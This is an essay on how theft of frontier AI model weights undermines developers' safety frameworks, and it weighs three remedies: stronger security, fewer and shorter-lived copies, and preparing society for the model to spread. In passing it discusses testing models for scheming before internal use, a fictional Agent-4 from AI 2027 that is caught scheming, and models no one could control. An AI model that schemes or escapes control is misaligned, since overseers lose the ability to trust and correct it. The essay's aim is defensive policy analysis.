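Companies' safety frameworks set conditions for their own models, and a less careful rival can make those conditions harder to keep. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed Anthropic to adjust its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

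The reasoning behind both is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them. A thief running a stolen copy would create the same situation. A theft could therefore pressure a developer to loosen the safeguards on the original model, even though most users would still be using it.

It also matters which stages a framework covers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with British evaluators before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the evaluators never see Agent-2. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies explicitly extend their safety policies to models they use internally, and test for scheming before that use begins. Such tests can delay a company's own use of a model, but not a thief's use of a copy stolen during testing.

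### Three remedies

A developer that takes theft seriously can try to prevent it, reduce what there is to steal, or prepare for the model to spread.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a stated security level before training the model or using it internally | Delay, and slower research afterwards | The developer can foresee the danger early enough, and rivals won't overtake it |
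| Keep the most dangerous models few and hold them briefly | Lost income, and fewer people to check the model | The developer can learn what it needs quickly |
| Plan from the start for the model to spread | Spending on defences, and limits on what anyone builds | Defences exist and people can put them in place in time |

The first remedy would have prevented the theft of Agent-2 if OpenBrain had raised its security far enough before training the model. If moving from SL3 to SL5 takes 12 months, a company with a six-month lead would fall behind if it stopped to wait. The company therefore has to start the security work long before the model exists, which is why RAND called in 2024 for investment to begin immediately. Most of the security specialists Dean polled thought companies would need government help to reach SL5. A lower level would cost less and still stop many thieves, though perhaps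 not the state in the story.

The second remedy works because the risk grows with both the number of copies and the time they exist. If each site holding the weights independently has a 1% chance of theft each month, ten sites over a year have a 70% chance of at least one theft. Two sites over two months have about a 4% chance. Limiting staff also helps, but Dean thinks that even a group of 200 carefully vetted employees would probably include a spy or someone being coerced.

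But secrecy can hinder safety work. In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers bring five times as much expertise to the problem and make groupthink less likely. They catch Agent-4 by questioning earlier versions of it that had been stored. If OpenBrain had kept its team tiny and deleted old weights promptly, it would have had neither the researchers nor the evidence. A developer could compromise by letting outsiders work on its premises and keeping a few old versions offline, though this would add some risk.

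Under the third remedy, a developer asks before training whether the world could cope if everyone eventually had the model. If not, it waits or builds something less dangerous, and society uses the adaptation buffer to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has a related proposal for AI systems that do AI research, which is to direct part of that research towards making models safer and society more resilient, while slowing the spread of existing abilities as little as possible. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. Preparation is useful against hacking and some biological threats, but it would do little against a model that no one could control. For those models, the remedy depends on nobody building them too early.

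Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power conflicts with the second remedy, because thieves could steal powerful models from more organisations. The slower pace would partly make up for this, because a thief who erased a developer's lead would gain far less. In AI 2027, OpenBrain in August 2027 improves its algorithms 25 times as fast as people could without AI, so a two-month lead represents 50 months of ordinary progress. At the ordinary speed, the same lead would represent two months.
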